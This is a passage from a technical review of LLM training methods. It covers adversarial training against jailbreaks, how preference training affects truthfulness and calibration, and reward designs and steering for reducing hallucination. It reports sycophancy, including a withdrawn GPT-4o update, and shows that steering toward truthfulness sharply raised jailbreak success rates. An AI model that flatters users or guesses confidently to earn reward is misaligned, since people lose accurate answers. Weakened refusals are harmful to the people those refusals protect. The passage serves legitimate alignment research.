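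One way to do this is to multiply a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. An answer that explains how to produce a toxic gas might score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 1 and 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A list of products to keep apart, with advice on ventilation, might score 1 and 0.8, for a reward of 0.8. Training then favors the third kind of answer, which reduces the conflict between helping and refusing.

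The method depends heavily on the judge, which must detect dangerous detail in answers that look helpful. Kim and colleagues considered a single reward for both safety and helpfulness but chose separate ones because a combined reward was harder to build. An attacker may also be able to combine several individually safe answers.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it and teach it to refuse the attacks that work. Formally, they look for weights $\theta$ that minimise the loss under the worst attack in some set $\mathcal{A}$:

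$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;L\big(\theta,a(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $a(x)$ is the request after the attack has changed it, and $L$ is high when the model answers harmfully. In practice, an automated attacker searches for prompts that elicit harmful answers, the developers add those prompts to the training data with safe answers, and the cycle repeats on the updated model. Kim and colleagues ran a single round, taking 800 of their harmful prompts from an automated attack on their own model after SFT.

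Lyu and colleagues apply the same idea to answers instead of prompts. They search for the harmful text most likely to stop the model from refusing at any point in a reply, and train the model to return to a refusal from there. They argue this is necessary because a model trained to recover from a harmful opening won't necessarily recover from harmful text later in the answer. Their first version improved resistance to harmful text in the middle of an answer and performed about as well as other methods against several common jailbreaks.

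Adversarial training protects best against attacks like those in $\mathcal{A}$, as the HarmBench model trained against GCG showed. A broader set of attacks helps, but each one takes computing time, and a model trained on thousands of disguised harmful requests may learn to refuse any request that looks disguised. Developers therefore need to include harmless requests with the same odd wording. Xue and colleagues' harmless versions worked better than ordinary instructions for the same reason.

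## Does preference training make answers less truthful?

In the most direct experiment so far, four small models became less accurate on a truthfulness test after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training. But most of the loss came from SFT, and an earlier OpenAI study found gains in truthfulness. The outcome seems to depend on which answers the training rewards, especially whether it ever rewards "I don't know". The same seems true of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't use preferences.

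### *More RLHF, More Trust?*

Li and colleagues trained three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the original Llama 7B. They tested each model before training, after SFT and after preference training. The training data came from Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, which has about 100,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. In SFT, the models learned to copy the preferred answers. The researchers then trained two versions of each SFT model, one with PPO and one with DPO. The reward model for PPO matched 69% of held-out preference labels.

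They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. They gave each model four or five possible answers and told it to repeat the correct one. Accuracy fell by 25% on average across all models and both methods. This appears to be a relative change, like the paper's other averages, so a model that had scored 40% would drop to 30%.

| Measure | Test | Average change | Main cause |
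|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Pick the true answer | 25% lower accuracy | SFT |
| Stereotypes | Say whether it agrees with 1,152 stereotyped statements | 150% more agreement | SFT |
| Privacy | Keep back details that the user has marked as private | 12% more leaks | PPO and DPO |
| Ethics | Recognise 983 wrong actions as wrong | 31% fewer misses | Both steps |
| Toxicity | Continue sentences that tend to draw offensive text | No clear change | None |

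The toxicity result suggests why SFT on preferred answers can do harm. A preferred answer is only the better of two, and 5.7% of the preferred answers in the dataset were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, including their flaws. PPO and DPO learn from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, so they can undo some of the damage. A preferred answer can also be false, if the rejected one was worse.

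The researchers also tried to trace the changes back to individual training examples. Li and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted for slightly more:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z')=-\nabla L(z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $z'$ is the test example and $L$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the change in the weights that raises an example's loss fastest, and the Hessian $H$ measures the curvature of the training loss. Roughly, if the two gradients point the same way, fitting the training example also helps fit the test example, and the influence is negative.

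The Hessian of a model with billions of weights is too large to invert, so the researchers used an approximation called DataInf. Depending on the step they were studying, they used the SFT loss, the reward model's loss for PPO, or the DPO loss. The test examples were the model's own outputs before and after that step. They reversed the sign of the scores and scaled them to between −1 and 1, so a high score means that a training example pushed the model in the direction it actually moved.

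For SFT on the largest Pythia model, the average truthfulness score was only 0.021. Li and colleagues interpret a low average as a sign that a few examples caused most of the change. In one pair they picked out, someone asks for the best-selling candy in the United States and neither answer names one, so a label on that pair can teach a model how to sound but can't teach it any facts about candy.

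These scores are only estimates. Li and colleagues suggest using them to remove harmful examples, but they don't report retraining a model without those examples to see whether its truthfulness recovered. They justify the approximation by saying that the losses are convex, but the losses are convex in the model's output scores, not in the weights that the formula uses.

It is doubtful how far the main result applies to current assistants, because the models tested were small and old, and were all trained on the same dataset, whose answers came from an early language model. Li and colleagues did not test larger models, but they expect similar trends in them because earlier research found that size alone does not make a model more trustworthy.

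The multiple-choice format is also a weakness. Models have no way to abstain, and they get no credit for a reply that doesn't repeat one of the options. Before training, the models repeated an option 92% to 100% of the time. The paper doesn't report this figure for the trained models, which had just learned to reply in a conversational style, so part of the fall in scores could be due to a change of format. In the paper's sample answer, the model gives the number of one option with the text of another.

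By contrast, Ouyang and colleagues had earlier reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. When the task was to work from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3, but the version with SFT alone made up even less. The full training therefore improved on the pretrained model in both tests, while the preference step improved on SFT in TruthfulQA but increased fabrication in the supplied-text tasks.

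### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is why their models agreed with more stereotypes after training, since labellers who choose the more helpful answer may reward agreement.

The researchers did not test this explanation, but their ethics result also fits it. In the stereotype test, "yes" is always the bad answer. For the ethics test, they asked whether an action was morally wrong, and "yes" was always correct because all 983 actions were wrong. A model that had merely learned to answer "yes" more often would do worse on stereotypes and better on ethics. The study found its largest deterioration on stereotypes and its one clear improvement on ethics, so both changes may come from this tendency.

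In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that matched the user's view to a correct one. This bias is worse than careless labelling because random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a shared preference for agreement does not, and the reward model learns it as if it were a sign of quality.

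In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become flattering and too quick to agree. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

### Calibration after RLHF

The best-known measurement of calibration is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the pretrained model's confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between the two) of 0.007. After further training that included PPO, the error was 0.074.

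The ideal RLHF solution shows how this can happen even when the reward model has no bias. Suppose a calibrated pretrained model gives one answer a 60% probability and another 40%, and these are also their chances of being right. The reward model can't tell which is right either, so it scores them 0.6 and 0.4. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the first answer by

$$e^{(0.6-0.4)/0.1}=e^{2}\approx 7.4$$

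The odds rise from 1.5 to about 11, so the trained model gives the first answer 92% of the time, although that answer is still only 60% likely to be right.

In this example, preference training improves accuracy but worsens calibration. If each model answers once, the pretrained model is right 52% of the time and the trained model 58%, because the trained model picks the better answer more often. However, its probabilities no longer show that it is guessing, and asking the question again will usually produce the same answer.

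Li and colleagues saw their models' outputs narrow in this way. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. Llama's perplexity on its own answers to prompts from the toxicity test fell from 6.38 before training to 6.10 after SFT and 5.72 after PPO.

Measurements on later models are less uniform. In the SimpleQA and PopQA studies described earlier, how often o1-preview repeated an answer and GPT-5 mini's stated confidence both partly predicted whether the answer was right. Neither study compares the same model before and after preference training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. They therefore show that a fully trained model can keep useful signs of uncertainty, but not how much the training weakened those signs.

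### Training on answers the model does not know

People who write or choose example answers often know facts that the model hasn't learned. If an SFT example gives the founding year of a small museum, and the model never learned that year in pretraining, the model can only memorise it. Over many such examples, the model may also learn to supply a date whenever someone asks for one.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues varied how many of the training examples contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples more slowly than the others, and it became more likely to hallucinate as it learned them. This would fit the large effect of SFT in Li and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has checked how many of the preferred answers contained facts that Pythia and Llama lacked.

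Reinforcement learning should be less prone to this problem, because the model trains on its own answers and does not have to imitate answers based on someone else's knowledge. DPO falls in between, because it usually trains on a fixed set of answers that another model may have written. Labellers who prefer the more specific answer in a pair will also push the model towards details it cannot support.

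### The hallucination tax

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the labeller with a program that compares the model's final answer with the correct one, so a confident tone doesn't raise the reward. But the usual reward is one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". This always favours guessing, whereas a labeller can prefer an honest admission to a bad guess. The right-or-wrong benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise favour guessing too.

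Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, a 1.5B Qwen2.5 maths model, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained each model with PPO on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt told the model to answer "I don't know" if it did not know. They then asked the models unanswerable questions. Some were maths problems that lacked necessary information, and others were factual questions such as where all aliens are located.

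All four models abstained less after training. On UMWP, a human-labelled set of unanswerable maths problems, the instruction-tuned Qwen model's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%. Shi and colleagues, who call abstention "refusal", say the training could cut the rate by more than 80%. That is a relative fall from a low starting point, since the models' abstention rates had averaged between 0% and 20% across the three unanswerable test sets before training. Most of the hallucinations on these questions predated the reinforcement learning.

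To fix this, they replaced some of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a point for answering "I don't know" to those. They had OpenAI's o3-mini create the unanswerable problems by rewriting existing ones, for example by deleting a key number or making a condition vague. In the paper's example, someone erases one number from a set of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1, and the solver must find it from the average of the rest. Without the words "starting at 1", the problem has many solutions. In response to this version, a model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37, while a model trained on the mixture said it did not know.

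In the table, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for training with 10% unanswerable problems.

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains, unanswerable maths (UMWP) | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 4% | 0% → 79% |
| Abstains, unanswerable factual questions | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 16% → 35% | 1% → 70% |
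| Accuracy, school maths (GSM8K) | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 80% → 80% | 83% → 79% |
| Accuracy, AMC 2023 competition | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 57% → 47% | 15% → 12% |

The remedy barely worked on the smallest model, which did not abstain reliably until 30% of the problems were unanswerable. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy more. When half were unanswerable, Qwen2.5 7B's average on the solvable tests fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

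The training rewards a model for noticing that a question has no answer, but not for admitting that it doesn't know an answer that exists. This supports a narrower conclusion than that of Shi and colleagues, who conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that a problem is missing a condition needed to solve it, and would solve it half the time if it were complete. Abstaining earns 0.30 points on average and answering earns 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35, so the model should answer. If the chance of a missing condition is 40%, abstaining earns 0.40 and answering earns 0.30, so it should abstain. If the problem is certainly complete, abstaining earns nothing, however hard the problem is.

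The models may have scored well on factual questions because they learned from maths when to say "I don't know", or because they learned to say it to anything that isn't a maths problem. The study can't separate these explanations, since the training data and all five sets of answerable questions contained only maths. Testing the trained models on answerable factual questions would.

The unanswerable problems also had flaws. Two of the researchers checked 300 samples from each of two candidate models and judged 87% of o3-mini's rewrites correct, though they agreed only moderately with each other (Cohen's kappa 0.52). Training may therefore have wrongly rewarded abstention on up to about one in eight of the "unanswerable" problems, which could explain some of the lost accuracy.

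### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025), also known as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, compared reasoning models with ordinary assistants on three hallucination tests. The table gives four of the comparisons, with the ordinary model's score first. Higher scores are better.

| Models | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
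| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |

The largest falls are in DeepSeek's "distilled" models, which had no reinforcement learning for reasoning. DeepSeek made them by SFT, training them to copy long answers written by R1. It built the 7B model on a maths version of Qwen, not on the assistant Li and Ng compare it with. o1, which did have large-scale reinforcement learning, scored higher than GPT-4o on all three tests. These comparisons are between released products, which differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning.

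The HaluEval-QA scores of 12% and 15% are also strangely low. The model sees two candidate answers and has to say which is correct, so random choice would score 50%, and ignorance alone can't explain scores so far below that. The distilled models may often have failed to give a verdict in the expected form, in which case the test was partly measuring format. This is less of a worry for DeepSeek-R1, because the researchers read 200 of the answers that R1 got wrong and V3 got right, and traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning.

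Li and Ng offer three theoretical causes, all of which come from rewarding only the final answer. If a model has a chance $p$ of answering correctly, most attempts teach it nothing when $p$ is small. The size of the noise in each update, relative to the average update, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

This is 1 when $p$ is 50%, but about 10 when $p$ is 1%, so learning is erratic on hard questions. Their second cause is that the model must keep trying varied answers to find one that earns a reward, and this variety introduces false statements. The third is that a model that always gives the same wrong answer always earns zero, so it never has a better attempt to learn from and the error stays.

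The first and third causes explain why reinforcement learning might fail to remove errors, but not why it would add them. The second does explain new errors, but it conflicts with several studies, surveyed by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, in which reinforcement learning made a model's outputs less varied. A simpler explanation is that the reward doesn't depend on the steps, so a model can earn the full reward for a right answer that it reached through a false claim. Li and Ng got better results when they also rewarded steps that the evidence supported, so the choice of reward seems to matter more than the use of reinforcement learning.

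The order of the training steps may matter as well. Hu and colleagues report that Yao and colleagues (2025) found SFT followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reduced hallucination, while either step alone tended to increase it. In other studies in the survey, SFT likewise made models worse on unfamiliar tasks, and later reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss. This would also explain why the distilled models, which stopped after SFT, did so badly, but not why DeepSeek-R1, which went through both steps, still scored below V3. Hu and colleagues treat the question as open.

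OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reported hallucination rates on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. But o3 was also more accurate than o1, at 59% compared with 47%, and OpenAI said that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false. If the rates are shares of all questions, as they seem to be, o3 attempted 92% of the questions and o1 only 63%. On that reading, about 36% of o3's attempts were wrong, compared with 25% of o1's, and o3's extra attempts were mostly wrong.

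| PersonQA (2025) | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of all questions | 47% | 59% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 16% | 33% |
| Not attempted | 37% | 8% |
| Wrong, of attempts | 25% | 36% |

The rise did not continue with GPT-5, released in August 2025. OpenAI reported that its reasoning version made 65% fewer false claims than o3 on prompts typical of ChatGPT use. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, which penalise wrong answers, GPT-5's published rates imply a score of about −10, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 44. These results show that a developer can train a strong reasoning model without hallucination getting steadily worse. We can't tell from them what caused the improvement, because OpenAI has not released versions of these models that differ only in their reinforcement learning.

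### The commit-abstain circuit

A model may answer an unanswerable question because it has no internal signal that the answer is missing, or because it has one and answers anyway. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the second case inside ten instruction-tuned models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used answerable and unanswerable questions from three datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension and questions that need several documents.

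Just before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tokens into those that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", and all the rest, and defined the commit-abstain margin as

$$\Delta(x)=\max_{t\in\mathcal{C}}z_t(x)-\max_{t\in\mathcal{A}}z_t(x)$$

Here $z_t(x)$ is the logit of token $t$ for question $x$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of abstaining tokens and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of all others. A margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering. In one example, a Qwen model had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, so its most likely answering token was about 26 times as probable as its most likely abstaining token. The sign of the margin matched the model's actual behaviour 97.6% of the time.

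When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the unanswerable one had the lower margin 81% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. But the margin was zero or above for 27% of the unanswerable questions (11% to 41% across the models), and the models answered those questions.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts responsible by putting a gate on each of a model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP sublayers, which process one token at a time. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that scales the part's output. They froze the model's weights and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they pushed every gate towards 1 in one run and towards 0 in another. Most gates moved in the direction they were pushed. The parts whose gates resisted form what they call the commit-abstain circuit,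 which made up 2% to 12% of the parts they examined, with a median of 5%.

The parts of the model that promote answering are concentrated in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining in later ones. Even when a model eventually abstained, the margin in favour of answering grew through the first 80% of the layers and then dropped sharply. When it answered an unanswerable question, the drop came later and was too small to make it abstain. On this account, the model initially favours answering and abstains only if later layers correct it enough.

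The researchers tested this by changing the parts directly. Multiplying the output of the abstention parts by up to 3 cut wrongful answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrongful abstention from 32.0% to 41.5%. Much stronger amplification of the answering parts almost eliminated wrongful abstention, while the same treatment of the abstention parts never eliminated wrongful answers. This suggests that the abstention parts have a weaker effect than the answering parts they counteract.

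Switching off the answering parts turned 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, even though removing parts with that label should have made the models abstain more. It also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These parts seem to carry information about whether a question has an answer, as well as pushing the models to give one.

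Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the circuit's activity to decide when the model should abstain. The classifier was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin, and wrongful abstention fell from 32% to 13%. It also improved decisions on two datasets not used in its training.

The study covers only questions with no answer, not the common case in which an answer exists and the model gets it wrong. It also doesn't show that preference training creates the circuit, because all ten models had already been instruction-tuned. A developer could run the same analysis on a single model after pretraining, after SFT and after preference training to see whether any of these steps strengthens the early push towards answering or weakens the late correction.

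## Can hallucination be trained down without weakening refusals?

Small open models state far fewer falsehoods after training that corrects preference labels for accuracy or rewards "I don't know". The effect on refusals is much less certain, because researchers who train for factuality mostly test with ordinary questions, not harmful requests. The main evidence that reducing hallucination weakens refusals comes from a different technique, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. Much of the weakening seems to come from the technique disturbing refusals directly, not from making the model more truthful.

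### Correcting preference labels with F-DPO

If a labeller prefers a confident false answer to a plain true one, DPO makes the false answer more likely. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose F-DPO, a variant that also uses a factuality label for each answer.

The training data started as about 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork, a public dataset. GPT-4o-mini labeled every answer 0 for factual or 1 for hallucinated. A language model also added two or three errors to correct answers, which created more pairs that contrast a correct answer with a false one. The final training set had 45,000 pairs.

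F-DPO changes ordinary DPO in two ways. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, it swaps them. It then adds a margin to every pair that has one factual and one hallucinated answer. In the notation used earlier for DPO, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l-\lambda d)\big)\big]$$

Here $d$ is the rejected answer's label minus the preferred answer's label. After the swap, $d$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 if both answers have the same label, in which case the loss is the same as in DPO. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the margin, and Chaduvula and colleagues recommend a value of 100.

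In the example of a bad label, a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the labeller prefers an elaborate answer that names Sydney to a short one that says Canberra. At the start of training, the model matches the reference, so $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are both zero. With $\beta=0.1$, the first update looks like this.

| Treatment of the pair | Number inside $\sigma$ | Loss | Weight of the update | Answer made more likely |
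|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original labels | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | Sydney |
| DPO, labels swapped | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | Canberra |
| F-DPO, $\lambda=20$ | −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | Canberra |
| F-DPO, $\lambda=100$ | −10 | 10.00 | almost 1 | Canberra |

The swap reverses the direction of the update, and the margin makes the update larger and keeps it large for longer. In DPO, the weight falls as the model learns to order the pair correctly. With $\lambda=100$, the weight stays close to 1 until the odds of Canberra over Sydney have grown by a factor of around $10^{43}$ compared with the reference model, so in practice the model never stops learning from such a pair. The weight can't exceed 1, which may be why Chaduvula and colleagues saw diminishing returns with $\lambda$ above 100.

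### Results of F-DPO

Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven instruction-tuned models with DPO and F-DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers from 0 to 10 for factuality, and any answer below 5 counted as a hallucination. The first three columns of results are for held-out questions from the same dataset, and the last two are for AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general prompts.

| Hallucination rate | Before | DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, F-DPO |
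|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models, which is further evidence that preference training on general data can make answers less truthful. F-DPO did better than DPO on every model, although it left the smallest Gemma worse than before training.

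On AlpacaEval the gains mostly disappeared. Qwen3 8B improved most on the original dataset but hallucinated more on AlpacaEval than it had before F-DPO. AlpacaEval left less room to improve, but the models may also have partly learned to avoid the kind of error that the researchers had a language model insert. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and judged the results, so the models may also have learned its particular preferences, though its scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample.

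TruthfulQA is a more independent check. Qwen2.5 14B picked the right answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. Accuracy fell the most after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), to 37.1%. SFT also caused the largest drop in the older Pythia and Llama models.

Both parts of F-DPO reduced hallucination. For Qwen2.5 14B, the rate fell from 8.0% under DPO to 3.6% with the swap alone, 3.2% with the margin alone and 0.8% with both. The margin can help without the swap because it makes training almost ignore mislabelled pairs. A mislabelled pair that keeps its original order has $d=-1$, so the number inside $\sigma$ starts at +10 and the pair's weight is nearly zero. The swap lets the model learn from the pair instead.

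Chaduvula and colleagues measured helpfulness instead of counting correct answers, so it is hard to say how many correct answers, if any, models lose with F-DPO. Helpfulness rose for all seven models on the original dataset. On AlpacaEval it hardly changed for five, while Llama 3.2 1B rose from 7.30 to 7.60 and Qwen3 8B fell from 8.21 to 8.00. A factuality score can also improve because a model makes fewer claims.

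Several other methods use preferences to train for factuality. As Chaduvula and colleagues describe them, FactTune ranks answers by factuality, FLAME uses separate rewards for factuality and instruction following, and Mask-DPO gives less weight to the hallucinated parts of an answer. F-DPO is simpler because it needs only one label per answer, but that label doesn't distinguish a small error from a complete fabrication. Under its labelling instructions, vague, incomplete and unverifiable answers also count as hallucinated, so the method partly trains for completeness.

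### Paying for abstention

F-DPO teaches a model which of two answers to prefer, but it doesn't directly teach when to give no answer. Reinforcement learning can do that with a reward for "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and abstaining earns $r$. A model with a chance $p$ of being right expects $2p-1$ from answering, so it should answer only if

$$p>\frac{1+r}{2}$$

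*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested different values of $r$ on two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B. The questions came from medical entrance exams and had four options, plus "I don't know". Each table entry gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer if chance of being right exceeds | Granite 2B | Qwen3 4B |
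|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At an abstention reward of −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of guessing one of four options correctly, so abstaining never has a higher expected reward than guessing, and neither model abstained. Granite's behaviour changed abruptly between −0.25 and 0. It was right on a little under half of the questions, so if its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, it would answer nearly every question when the threshold was below about 47% and almost none when it was above. The results roughly match this, although the few answers it still gave at a reward of 0 were right 71% of the time.

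Qwen did better with a reward of 0.3, giving 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than before training, but it also gave 17 fewer right ones. With a reward of 0, it gave about 10 fewer right answers and as many wrong answers as before. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

The method failed to teach Granite to abstain on open-ended maths problems. Granite got more of them right after training, but it never said "I don't know", because it had done so in only 0.03% of its answers beforehand. With eight attempts per problem, only about one problem in 400 would produce an abstention to reward.

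Jha and colleagues therefore first used SFT to teach Granite to say "I don't know", by making that the target answer for a random 30% of training questions. After reinforcement learning, the share of wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and the share of right answers fell from 46% to 35%. They expected better results from replacing only the answers to questions Granite had got wrong, but this made about 60% of the SFT answers "I don't know", and the share of right answers fell to 21%.

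### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, got much better results with the same kind of reward. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. Both studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that has the model answer each question several times and compares each reward with the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

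Training makes an answer more likely if $\hat{A}_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four attempts at a question produce one abstention and three wrong answers. The average reward is −0.75, so $\hat{A}_i$ is 1.73 for the abstention and −0.58 for each wrong answer. If the four attempts instead produce two right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average reward is 0.25 and $\hat{A}_i$ for the abstention is −0.30. Training with this reward therefore makes the model more likely to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and less likely to abstain on questions it usually gets right.

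If the reward scored abstaining as a wrong answer, all four responses in the first group would get the same reward. The model would learn nothing from that group, even though abstaining was the best response.

Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows average results without retrieved documents. The remaining answers are mostly abstentions.

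| Training | Llama, right | Llama, wrong | Qwen, right | Qwen, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 53% | 23% | 61% |
| SFT on correct answers | 25% | 75% | 21% | 79% |
| RLHF | 21% | 58% | 22% | 63% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown answers | 20% | 34% | 10% | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 37% | 63% | 29% | 71% |
| TruthRL | 31% | 21% | 19% | 13% |

Compared with no training, TruthRL led Llama to give about 1 fewer right answer and about 33 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Qwen gave 4 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. Compared with training on a right-or-wrong reward, TruthRL led to 6 fewer right answers for Llama and 10 fewer for Qwen. When the models had retrieved documents, TruthRL raised Llama's share of right answers from 38% to 44%, but the right-or-wrong reward raised it to 52%.

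The value of the abstention reward again affected the balance between right and wrong answers. On CRAG with retrieved documents, raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 per 100 questions and right answers by about 1. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by only a further 3.6 and right answers by about a further 6.

The models still answered questions outside their training subject, rather than saying "I don't know" to all of them. After training on factual questions, Llama scored 84.6% on school maths problems, compared with 83.0% before, and abstained on only 2.7%. The earlier study of the hallucination tax could not rule out indiscriminate abstention, because its answerable test questions were all in maths. In the TruthRL study, a model trained by SFT to abstain when it did not know the answer abstained indiscriminately, on 91% of the maths problems.

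A prompt can also reduce errors without any training, though the model then withholds some correct answers. On PopQA, Zong and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a prompt with honesty principles, payoffs and a request for its confidence. The model withheld 64% of the answers it would otherwise have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so any refusal behaviour they contain is still there.

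### Steering a model towards truthfulness

The claim that making a model more truthful weakens its refusals comes mainly from Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*. They used activation steering, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activations while it writes. A coefficient controls how far the activations move in the vector's direction.

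To find a direction for hallucination, the researchers trained a tiny add-on to Llama 3 8B Instruct on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers. The add-on could shift the model's activations along only one line. Adding the resulting vector makes the model less accurate, so they subtracted it to make the model more truthful. They then measured accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions and the attack success rate (ASR) on two sets of harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

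| Coefficient | TruthfulQA accuracy | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (towards hallucination) | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 (no steering) | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

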